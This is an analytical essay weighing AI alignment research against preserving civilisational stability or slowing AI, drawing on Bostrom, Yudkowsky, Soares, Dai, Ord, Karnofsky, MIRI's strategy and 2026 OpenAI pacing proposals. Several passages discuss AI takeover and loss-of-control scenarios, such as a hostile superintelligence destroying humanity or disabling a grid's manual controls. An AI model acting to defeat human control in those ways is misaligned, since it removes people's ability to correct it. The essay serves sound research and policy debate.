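Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humanity would have to survive both nanotechnology and superintelligence if nanotechnology came first, but only superintelligence if that came first, because it could then deal with nanotechnology. He expects a well-designed superintelligence to protect people from asteroids and natural pandemics, and to make fewer dangerous mistakes with new technologies than people would. If a single superintelligence ended up in charge of the world, it could also prevent wars and arms races.

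Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of surviving both is 50%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 45%.

The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but Bostrom notes that further research might make it safer. If the extra years raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%, the chance of surviving both technologies with nanotechnology first would be 54%, which is better than 50%. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of alignment above about 56%. So someone can accept Bostrom's point about order and still want superintelligence to arrive later. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's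 reasoning, gives his more general principle as slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risk. Under this principle, alignment research seems worth speeding up even if superintelligence itself should be slowed down.

Yudkowsky also argues that humanity will eventually die out unless it drives every risk almost to zero, just as a person who never aged would eventually die in an accident. Even if the total risk were only one in a million each year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Yudkowsky doubts that human institutions can be that careful for that long, but thinks that smarter-than-human minds might be.

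The length of time greatly affects how much this argument adds. Suppose the background risk is 0.2% a year, developers align a superintelligence ten years from now, and it might then end that risk completely.

| Period from today | Chance of surviving background risk if the AI doesn't help | If it certainly helps | If there is an even chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 82% | 98% | 90% |
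| 1,000 years | 14% | 98% | 56% |

If aligned superintelligence were certain to help lower the background risk, raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point would be about a fifth more valuable over a century than under the product argument alone. Over a thousand years, it would be about seven times as valuable. The argument is therefore strongest for people who care about the distant future and doubt that humanity could lower the background risk without superintelligence.

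### What that protection depends on

Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would protect people because its goals would be good for them. An AI aligned just with its developers would protect people only if whoever controlled it decided to use it against pandemics and nuclear war, and kept doing so.

The AI also has to be able to provide the protection. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which a single hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, and no AI can stop researchers from building more. He thinks humanity is doomed in that case, because someone will eventually build a hostile one. He considers this scenario unlikely, but it is still a worry because, as he says in the same chapter, attack tends to be easier than defence. People made guns centuries before they made bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

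If that remains true, an aligned superintelligence may have to stop people from making certain weapons, since it could not block every attack. To do that, it might have to monitor laboratories and computers worldwide. Whoever controlled such a system would come close to having permanent power over everyone, which is another danger humanity has to avoid. People might find a way to limit that power, but a plan to solve every other risk with aligned AI has to include one.

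Finally, civilisation has to last until the AI is built. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a critique of the institute that became MIRI, objected that human-level AI might be so far off that people would have to deal with the other risks without its help. Some supporters replied that humanity needs a friendly AI to survive in the long run, so it might as well concentrate on building one now. *Other Existential Risks* found some merit in this reply but argued that the lost chances to prevent nearer disasters outweighed it.

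The essay *Orders of Doom* divides the question into cases. If people could soon build both a friendly AI and a hostile one, the friendly AI is the most important thing to work on, because it would solve everything else and nothing else would matter without it. If they could soon build only a hostile one, friendly AI is still important, but they would first have to hold off other catastrophes, including the hostile AI, perhaps for a long time. In the essay's example, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, did more for humanity that night than he would have by working out half the design of a friendly AI.

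The objection about timing was stronger in 2010 than it is now. At a background risk of 0.2% a year, a fifty-year wait carries nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe, but a ten-year wait carries only 2%. Leading companies expect to hand AI research over to AI agents by 2028, so the wait for superintelligence may be short. But the sooner superintelligence arrives, the more likely the world is to be in the case described in *Orders of Doom* where developers can build a superintelligence but can't yet align one.

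*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* is a paper on the many challenges that rapid AI progress could bring. In a 2025 online discussion of it, one commenter accepted that failed alignment would undermine nearly every other issue. The commenter pointed out, however, that this doesn't make alignment overwhelmingly the most important thing to work on, because that also depends on how likely failure is and how much anyone can do about it.

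### Research that extra people can't speed up

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment research has to begin early if it takes a long time from start to finish. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these come in five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other hundred come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

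The whole project therefore takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the four long pieces can slip by only one year. A discovery that brought AGI forward by two years would leave too little time to finish them, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the other work.

Soares thinks the slow part of alignment research is finding the right concepts. A thousand physicists could not have developed general relativity sooner, and sometimes a field has to train a new generation that has learned a flawed theory and can think beyond it. Observing how existing AI models behave is much easier to divide among many researchers.

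Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in 2006, citing a rule of thumb that nobody does outstanding work in a field without ten years of effort. He concluded that people who might make progress on Friendly AI should start training years before anyone urgently needs them. He predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for the subject, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to mention it and produce "a mess of false solutions". He did want more funding, but for young researchers who were already interested.

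A commenter on Soares's post objected that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, as the rapid technological progress during wars shows. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could work on it in parallel. That is a fair description of how some fields develop, but it doesn't establish how long the first stage lasts. Soares made up the 25-year figure as an illustration, and the argument would be far less worrying if the longest piece took three years.

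A more serious problem for the argument is that Soares assumes all the researchers are human. AI agents already do most of the work of building new AI at the leading companies. If agents could also do conceptual alignment research at ten times human speed, work that would take people 25 years would take two and a half. Another commenter suggested that if AI improves slowly enough, each generation of aligned systems could help researchers align the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that automation can do more than add researchers. Each copy of an AI system could also become more intelligent, and better at choosing what to research, much faster than a person can.

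But the same agents would speed up the development of superintelligence. If developers have three years of sequential work left and alignment researchers have 25, making both groups ten times faster still means the alignment researchers finish more than two years after the developers. AI agents help only if they speed up alignment more than they speed up everything else, or if developers agree to wait. Researchers would also have to trust the agents' alignment work before anyone knew how to align the agents reliably.

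The argument also doesn't always recommend alignment research. If the sequential work takes 25 years and superintelligence arrives in five, starting today rather than next year doesn't help unless somebody delays superintelligence. Soares wrote the post to criticise researchers who justify advancing AI in general by saying that they advance alignment even more. In his view, they use up scarce time to get more of a kind of research that isn't scarce.

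### How few people work on it

Alignment is a small field, so a new researcher can choose among important projects that nobody has tried, whereas thousands of people already work on pandemics, war and climate change. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", listed language, creativity and self-improvement among its topics but did not mention safety. In his chapter, Yudkowsky complains that in 2007 friendly AI was still so far from most researchers' minds that they didn't notice it was missing.

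*Other Existential Risks* raises two objections to the argument that alignment should come first because it is neglected. It argues that all existential risks got very little attention, so AI was not unusually neglected. It also argues that people may neglect a problem because they know they can do nothing about it.

A commenter named Carl replied that people pay attention to most existential risks because they worry about smaller disasters of the same kind. Governments fund defences against engineered diseases because an ordinary outbreak could kill many people, and they try to prevent nuclear war because of the casualties they expect, with little thought of human extinction. Climate policy also rests mostly on harms well short of extinction. All of this work reduces existential risk as a side effect. In 2010, there were hardly any smaller AI disasters to worry people, so AI risk got little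 of this help. This offers an explanation for the neglect of AI risk other than hopelessness.

AI systems now have smaller versions of the alignment problem. Companies want products that follow instructions, so they have a commercial reason to fix models that don't. A count of everyone who works on "alignment" would therefore include both people who make today's products more reliable and people who study systems more capable than humans. The argument that alignment is neglected is much stronger for the study of these more capable systems.

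### Whether solving the visible problems makes things worse

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, goes further and argues that some alignment research may do harm. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI while such a problem remains unsolved, but leaders may deploy one without noticing its "illegible" problems, which are obscure or hard to understand.

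If researchers solve a legible problem, leaders see one less reason to wait and deploy advanced AI sooner, which leaves less time to work on the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value for reducing existential risk. It is best to make illegible problems legible, which Dai considers almost as good as solving them. Once a problem is legible, researchers who care about existential risk should consider moving on, because solving it could do harm if other problems are still illegible.

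Dai worked this out while trying to explain a feeling of unease at the news that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai felt this way despite having long wanted more philosophers in the field.

Dai's list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before they help with safety research. Dai also thinks attack will probably remain easier than defence, which would make it harder for aligned AI to protect everyone.

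Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait for even the legible problems to be solved before deploying AI. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will deploy AI whatever problems remain, solving a legible problem doesn't speed up deployment, and the usual reasons for solving it still hold. Dai's argument works best if leaders are careful only about the dangers they understand. Dai accepted a version of the point, and suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that decision-makers don't realise they should worry about problems they can't see.

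Another reply, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve some legible problems before they can tackle the illegible ones. Learning to align current models, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers, could build the knowledge needed to align systems that are more capable than people. Dai responds by asking whether some even less legible problems would be safer to work on. That doesn't really answer Christiano, because skipping the easier work saves no time if the harder work depends on it.

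Another commenter argued that people could put off the philosophical problems until they had built an AI that lets them correct it. Dai worries that somebody would have to decide how to correct it, and that person could be wrong about what is good.

Dai's objection means that "alignment" is too broad a priority, but it doesn't count against putting alignment first as such. An extra million pounds spent on problems that would otherwise delay a product launch might shorten the time available, while the same money spent on problems that nobody at the company has noticed might not.

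### Who holds the view now

Yudkowsky and Soares still regard misaligned superintelligence as the overriding danger. The subtitle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is "why superhuman AI would kill us all". But their institute, MIRI, no longer expects researchers to solve alignment in time. It now puts gaining time first and campaigns for governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

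Other people still put alignment research first, in different ways. Dai wants effort to go to problems that leaders overlook. Cross and colleagues, mostly at Dovetail Research, continue to study in theory what happens when a powerful system has slightly wrong goals. Carlsmith chose to work on alignment at a company that builds frontier models. That makes sense if alignment methods have to reach developers quickly, but less so if Dai is right about deployment.

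In the 2025 discussion of *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, one participant wanted to leave the paper's other challenges until developers could build superintelligence safely, or until the world had agreed to accept whatever risk remained. Another participant agreed that anyone who thinks AI takeover is by far the most likely result of building superintelligence should focus on preventing takeover, which includes preventing superintelligence.

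## The case for first keeping civilisation stable and able to respond

Alignment researchers need salaries, computers, colleagues in other countries and governments willing to act on their findings, none of which alignment research produces. Their work depends on major powers staying at peace, universities and laboratories staying open, and no pandemic destroying the society that funds it. People who would secure these conditions before alignment think that some of them are fragile and that protecting them would also lower risks unrelated to AI.

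Few people who make this case want alignment research to stop in the meantime. The disagreement is mostly about where extra effort should go. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord suggests that people in computer science and mathematics think seriously about working on alignment.

### How a war or a pandemic would reach alignment research

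A war between great powers could cause an existential catastrophe directly or make another danger worse. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) adds that tension between such powers can do damage without fighting, because it weakens cooperation and encourages dangerous competition.

If the United States and China went to war, some alignment researchers would die, and more would leave the field because their governments needed them for weapons work or because they could no longer work abroad. Losing even a few researchers could hurt the field. If Soares is right that the slow part of alignment research is finding the right concepts, a few dozen people may be doing most of that work, and training replacements could take years.

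Both governments would also have good reasons to keep their AI work secret, including its failures. A researcher might then spend a year on a safety method that another laboratory already knew to be useless, and outsiders couldn't check whether a new system was safe.

Each side would probably hurry to develop AI, too. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, points out that wars usually speed up technological development, often through public funding, and make countries more willing to take risks to get a technology first. Tse gives the example of India, which developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* warns that countries racing to build more powerful AI might pay less attention to safety and so be more likely to build a misaligned system.

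Finally, the war would end any talks about limiting dangerous AI systems or letting foreign inspectors examine them. This may be the most likely of these harms, because hostility alone could cause it.

War might, however, give alignment researchers more time. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and a war that destroyed them would slow AI development, perhaps by years. Researchers would benefit only if they could still work during those years.

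A pandemic would give countries less reason to race. Most alignment research happens on computers, so another pandemic like COVID-19 would interrupt it without stopping it. But if a pandemic killed a third of the population, power and food supplies might fail, and governments would have little attention to spare for AI. Ord (2024) says in *The Precipice revisited* that COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in global institutions but also spurred progress in vaccines. A major war could also leave humanity more vulnerable to a later pandemic, as Effective Thesis notes.

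Even healthy governments at peace can fail to act on what they know. Ord told 80,000 Hours about a British research site with the highest level of biosecurity, where foot-and-mouth disease escaped through a leaking pipe. The site got its licence renewed, and two weeks later the virus leaked again. Governments also have weak incentives to reduce existential risk. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so a British government that considers only its own citizens counts about 1% of the benefit and might spend a hundred times too little. Ignoring future generations makes the shortfall even larger.

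To justify securing these conditions first, someone has to estimate how much existential risk a condition such as great-power hostility adds. Showing that alignment research depends on them isn't enough, as with the vaccination clinic's dependence on electricity.

### Risk factors as a reason for priority

People usually divide existential risk by cause, with separate figures for asteroids, pandemics and AI. In a 2020 talk, Ord said his earlier work in global health had suggested another way to divide it. Researchers who study the world's burden of disease count the ill health due to cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, a total that includes many diseases. Ord similarly asks how much existential risk would disappear if there were no chance of a great-power war this century.

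Ord estimates that eliminating great-power war would remove as much as a tenth of the total existential risk this century. He puts that total at about one in six, so the risk would fall by up to about 1.7 percentage points. He thinks countries would then cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

Ord argues that all natural existential risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, together come to less than one in 2,000 per century, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries of them. If existential risk falls in proportion to the chance of war, cutting that chance by 3% of its current level would do at least as much good as eliminating all natural risks.

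Ord's figure of a tenth is a guess, though, and nobody can eliminate great-power war. A funder would need to know how much another million pounds would lower the chance of such a war, which the figure doesn't show.

Ord guesses that climate change has about a one in 1,000 chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that its contribution as a risk factor is between 0.1% and 1%. Climate change strains relations between countries and takes up effort that people could spend on other problems. The figures for different risk factors overlap, so they can't be added together. A world without great-power war might cope better with climate change, for example, and would then gain less from solving it.

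Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), also recommend working on risk factors, such as bad global governance, that weaken humanity's defences against extinction.

Work on a risk factor can improve several requirements at once, which complicates the product argument because that argument compares projects that each improve one. The table uses the three invented requirements from earlier to compare a project that helps only alignment with one that reduces hostility between great powers.

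| Requirement | No project | Alignment project | Peace project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers solve alignment | 50% | 53% | 52% |
| No war or pandemic ends civilisation | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Nobody seizes permanent control | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| All three | 36% | 38.2% | 38.3% |

The peace project does slightly more good overall, although it does less for the requirement least likely to be met. Most of its benefit still comes through alignment, because a calmer world gives developers less reason to rush. If it had no effect on alignment, the chance of meeting all three requirements would rise only to 36.9%. So for someone pessimistic about alignment, the case for working on peace depends heavily on whether peace makes AI safer.

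### Safety first, ideals later

Ord also divides humanity's long-term strategy into three stages. Humanity would first reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then spend as long as necessary on a "long reflection" about what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards start creating that future. As he put it to 80,000 Hours, people should put out the fires and install alarms and sprinklers before deciding how to use their resources.

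Survival comes first because later generations can work out what an ideal world looks like, but only if the present world survives. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 40% chance of lasting five centuries and a 16% chance of lasting ten. Ord therefore thinks the current dangerous period can last only a few centuries before humanity either lowers the risk or succumbs to it.

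Existential security includes safety from AI, so Ord's strategy doesn't put peace or pandemic prevention ahead of alignment, but it does affect what alignment has to achieve. If humanity can postpone its final choice of values, developers need AI systems that keep people safe and leave them free to change their minds, but they don't need a complete account of what is good.

Humanity may not get to reflect on its long-term aims if superintelligence arrives soon, because a government or company that controlled it might settle those aims first. Ord expects people to fight over the future once they realise that they can shape it, and considers today's political debate far too poor for such reflection. Institutions that could stop one group from deciding for everyone would therefore have to exist before superintelligence does, which is another argument for working on them early.

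### What Karnofsky and MIRI disagreed about

On 16 January 2014, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, met Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky already thought reducing existential risks was a great opportunity for donors and had far too little funding. But he thought general improvements to the world might do more for the long-run future than projects built around a particular forecast.

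In the transcript by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Karnofsky draws a graph showing that living standards and human control over the environment were flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He says nobody really knows why, so a disaster that left many survivors might still remove something progress depends on. He therefore sees little point in sharply distinguishing disasters that could kill everyone from other global catastrophes. Yudkowsky replies that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ruining the future is 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can estimate the probabilities well enough to use it.

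That doubt was behind Karnofsky's main argument. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," he said, while the record of doing good was very good. People who cured diseases or invented useful machines had often changed civilisation in ways they never planned. Wealth and health also give more people the freedom to think about unusual problems. Karnofsky thought MIRI owed its existence to this, and suggested that Bill Gates might have been working on global catastrophes if Africa had had fewer health problems.

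The three of them didn't test the claim about track records against any list of past projects, and one case they discussed counts partly against it. The physicist Leó Szilárd correctly made a specific forecast, that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and acted on it by arranging for Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter. Yudkowsky doubted that a modern president would read such a letter, and used the story to argue that governments had become worse at handling strange emergencies. Karnofsky thought that society had become better at noticing such emergencies.

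Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed that ordinary good works make the world richer and more capable, but they worried that a richer world would speed up AI development more than alignment research. Soares later argued that alignment research is harder than AI development to divide among many people. Suppose developers would build AGI in 30 years and researchers would solve alignment in 28. If faster growth reduced these figures to 22 and 26 years, alignment would arrive four years late instead of two years early. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were much less sure that growth was harmful than of their other claims about AI, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, a summary that Karnofsky wrote and they edited.

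Karnofsky thought that faster development was probably safer. If more people work on reducing dangers than on creating them, faster progress leaves less time for somebody to develop a terrible weapon by luck. This is an argument about state risk, where a shorter dangerous period means less total risk if the annual risk stays the same.

Yudkowsky objected that people rarely pay for prevention until something has gone badly wrong, and that the research then takes time. If biotechnology advances quickly, he argued, the first home-made virus to escape will be more dangerous, and the world will have less time to prepare for the next one. In effect, he doubted that the annual risk would stay the same when progress sped up.

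Karnofsky conceded that his reasoning fails for someone who has found one specific risk, has a plan for it and sees nobody else working on it. Such a person has good reason to want everybody else to slow down. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser saw AI this way, and that this was where he and they differed.

Yudkowsky then asked whether their whole disagreement came down to how they pictured AI developing, and Karnofsky said that was possible. Karnofsky thought AGI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well, whereas Yudkowsky put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 50%. Earlier, though, Karnofsky had said their main disagreement was about how much anyone can know about the future. The two explanations are compatible, because a person who distrusts detailed forecasts will also distrust a detailed forecast of an AI catastrophe.

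Later events fit Yudkowsky's suggestion, since Karnofsky's priorities changed when his view of AI did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, lists the risks from advanced AI as one of the three. That year Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he led, made those risks a major priority and placed a larger "bet" on them than on its other focus areas.

### Resilience without alignment as the deciding factor

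Ord and Karnofsky both treat a stable civilisation as a way to reduce existential risk, including the risk from misaligned AI. Some researchers want stronger institutions but don't accept that alignment will decide how the future goes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks, "of which alignment is only one part". They call resilience the most neglected part today and want it to become central.

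Proponents favour putting stability first partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A company might align its own model perfectly and still be unable to control what other people do with other models. Society would then need defences that work whether the trouble comes from a misaligned system, a criminal or a software bug.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI capabilities do. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They would study how to make trials faster and better, whereas others would either expect superintelligence to remove the obstacle or treat it as permanent. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, institutions have time to adapt, and a single failure of alignment is less likely to decide the whole outcome.

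Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a "normal" AI could still have large effects. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The alignment-first case depends on something close to that picture, because it assumes that one badly aligned system could defeat everyone else.

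Resilience might matter soon in power grids and hospitals. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. A power company that could still run its grid by hand after its AI failed would be safer whatever the cause, so it could prepare without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

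But an AI trying to disable the grid, if it were much more capable than the company's engineers, might disable the manual controls too. Those who put alignment first fear a failure that leaves people unable to respond, and resilience helps less in that case. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if so, that isn't evidence against the essay's argument. The reply calls for better governance as well as progress on alignment, so even this critic doesn't want to rely on technical work alone.

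Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence for their doubts about a sudden leap. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which is necessary because such results can go out of date within months.

### The alignment-first reply

Someone who puts alignment first can agree that peace and good government matter and still think the next pound would be poorly spent on them.

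One complaint is that broad work takes too long. Ord finds it encouraging that within ten years of the start of the environmental movement, nearly every English-speaking country had a minister for the environment. That is fast for politics, but too slow if AI agents are running AI research by 2028. New institutions may also have little power. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but Ord said in 2020 that the commissioner had no binding powers and, he thought, spent no time on risks to humanity as a whole. The complaint about speed also applies to some alignment research. If the right concepts take 25 years to find, as in Soares's illustration, they will also come too late.

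Critics also complain that broad causes already have plenty of money and people. Ord shares this worry even though he promotes the idea of risk factors. He told 80,000 Hours that the idea is "dangerous", because people could use it to justify general work on things everyone already considers important, such as better education. They would then neglect specific risks on which a few extra people could achieve much more. Nearly everything affects a large risk factor such as great-power war, so one more person may make very little difference to it.

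Governments spend heavily on defence and diplomacy, but resilience may still be neglected, since that spending doesn't necessarily prepare a particular hospital for the failure of its AI. Even Yudkowsky didn't think that alignment should get every extra dollar. In 2014 he guessed that AI research could use perhaps $10 million a year before returns fell off. He said that, possibly before then, he would start to worry about the lack of rapid defences against engineered viruses and bacteria.

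The most serious objection to broad work is that it might do harm. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky worried that economic growth might do so, and Ord doesn't know whether faster growth would be good or bad for the long-run future. He considers the question secondary because he expects faster growth to have a small effect compared with direct work on existential risk.

The complaint is much weaker against efforts to prevent war or pandemics. Yudkowsky did say that peace, like growth, would bring more bad things as well as more good ones, and a peaceful world might well have more money for AI. But war makes governments hurry and hide what they are doing, which is worse for safety. Ord adds that safety measures seldom do net harm by making people reckless. For example, shelters against nuclear winter might make leaders slightly more willing to go to war, but that would normally cancel only part of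 the protection.

These complaints do not rule out narrower work. Ord wants all companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous pathogens, as some already do. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* says that reducing the risk of great-power war is very difficult, but that experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI are particularly needed. If such experts helped the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI laboratories, each country would have less reason to fear falling behind, and alignment researchers might get more time.

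## The case for first gaining time by slowing AI

Peace between great powers would help alignment partly by giving researchers more time. Some people think time is the most important precondition, and would gain it by slowing or stopping the development of advanced AI. Many of them are very pessimistic about alignment. They agree that alignment is the requirement least likely to be met, but don't think more alignment research is the best way to meet it.

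Suppose alignment research will take between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. If developers build superintelligence in T years, the chance that researchers finish first is (T − 10)/40 for T from 10 to 50, and zero for smaller T. A donor can fund a project that makes all alignment research 10% faster, so that researchers do 5.5 years of work in five years.

| Years until superintelligence | Chance of solving alignment in time | Chance with 10% faster research | Gain |
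|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 10 | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| 30 | 50% | 57.5% | 7.5 points |

If superintelligence is five years away, the project achieves nothing. If somebody delays superintelligence by 25 years, the delay adds 50 percentage points and the same project adds another 7.5. If some of the research can't be hurried at all, as Soares argued, the project adds less and the delay matters even more.

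A short delay is also useless in this example, because moving superintelligence from five years away to eight leaves the chance of success at zero. Real research has no such hard minimum, so the real chances would be tiny rather than zero, but people this pessimistic still have reason to want a very long halt.

Someone who expects the research to take between 2 and 10 years gets a different answer. With five years left, the chance of success is 37.5%. Speeding up the research by 10% adds about 6 percentage points, and one extra year adds 12.5. For this person, it is worth funding alignment research now and worth seeking even a modest delay.

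### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best-known case of an organisation moving from alignment research to gaining time. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It concentrated on the theory of intelligent agents from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

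MIRI changed its strategy again in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its priorities became, in order, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explaining the danger to the public, and doing research. MIRI still paid for some technical alignment work, but had become more pessimistic that such work would "have time to bear fruit" unless governments gave the field more time.

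MIRI had changed its mind for two reasons. First, it had lost hope in a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023, were more impressive than some of its staff expected. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. Second, MIRI was surprised by how seriously people outside the field took the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a Senate meeting on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

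In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI says it is more hopeful about such agreements only "relatively speaking". MIRI concedes in its strategy announcement that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but adds that every other plan it knows of looks even less likely to work.

In May 2024, MIRI said it would campaign to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected political bargaining to reduce any weaker request to ineffective compromises, so its staff would say bluntly that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including policymakers' children. Meanwhile, they would ask governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal powers and control over computing hardware needed to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to.

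One MIRI staff member publicly disagreed with the new priorities. They supported a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's long-term advantage was in research, especially research that would help regulators write safety standards. They also doubted that governments would pass substantial regulation within one to three years, and expected more from persuading scientists and the decision-makers at AI companies.

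### The 2025 book

MIRI's campaign plan included a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge anything like today's. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training them instead of designing them part by part, so developers can't choose a system's goals precisely or check afterwards which goals it has.

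Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw on the book for two reasons why alignment is hard. The first is that people don't know their own values well enough to specify them, so, like King Midas, they may get exactly what they asked for rather than what they want. The second is Yudkowsky's older point that developers have to align a superintelligence on the first attempt.

When Yudkowsky made that point in 2008, he wanted young researchers to start training early. By 2025, he and Soares wanted governments to stop the work that makes superintelligence possible. They propose an international treaty under which anyone with more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, roughly what one server holds, would have to be monitored. They would also ban publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques.

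Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their priority without becoming more hopeful about alignment. In the *s*/*a* rule from Elga and colleagues, *s* is the chance of surviving a risk and *a* is how much a unit of money raises that chance. In 2014, when MIRI still put alignment research first, Yudkowsky already thought *s* was below 50% for misaligned AI. He and Soares now also think *a* is close to zero for alignment research, because they expect the research to run out of time. A halt would be another way to raise *s*. It would also raise *a*, as in the table, where the same research project is worth nothing with five years left and 7.5 points with thirty.

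### What the extra time is for

In most versions of this argument, people spend the extra time on alignment research. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares instead think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would first make people more intelligent, for instance by copying human minds into computers ("uploading"), and leave alignment to those smarter people.

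One reader of the announcement argued that uploading is decades away, in which case a pause of two or three years would not help this plan. Another wanted to start training uploading researchers immediately, so they could make the most of a pause that might not last. A third doubted that uploads would be safe, because even a kind person, given superhuman abilities and the equivalent of millions of years to act, might destroy everyone else by accident.

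Neither MIRI nor Soares wants a permanent halt. MIRI says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and waste a great deal of potential. But regulators may not be able to tell when it is safe to end a halt. Soares suggested human enhancement partly because it is easier to tell whether it has worked.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

By the end of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were also proposing limits, though much looser ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies agree on common limits for their models and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

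On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made this part of a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

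Altman and Brockman want limits even on an AI that does what people intend. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that an AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if it were "perfectly aligned". On this view, solving alignment wouldn't by itself justify going ahead at full speed, because people would also need time to keep up with what they had built.

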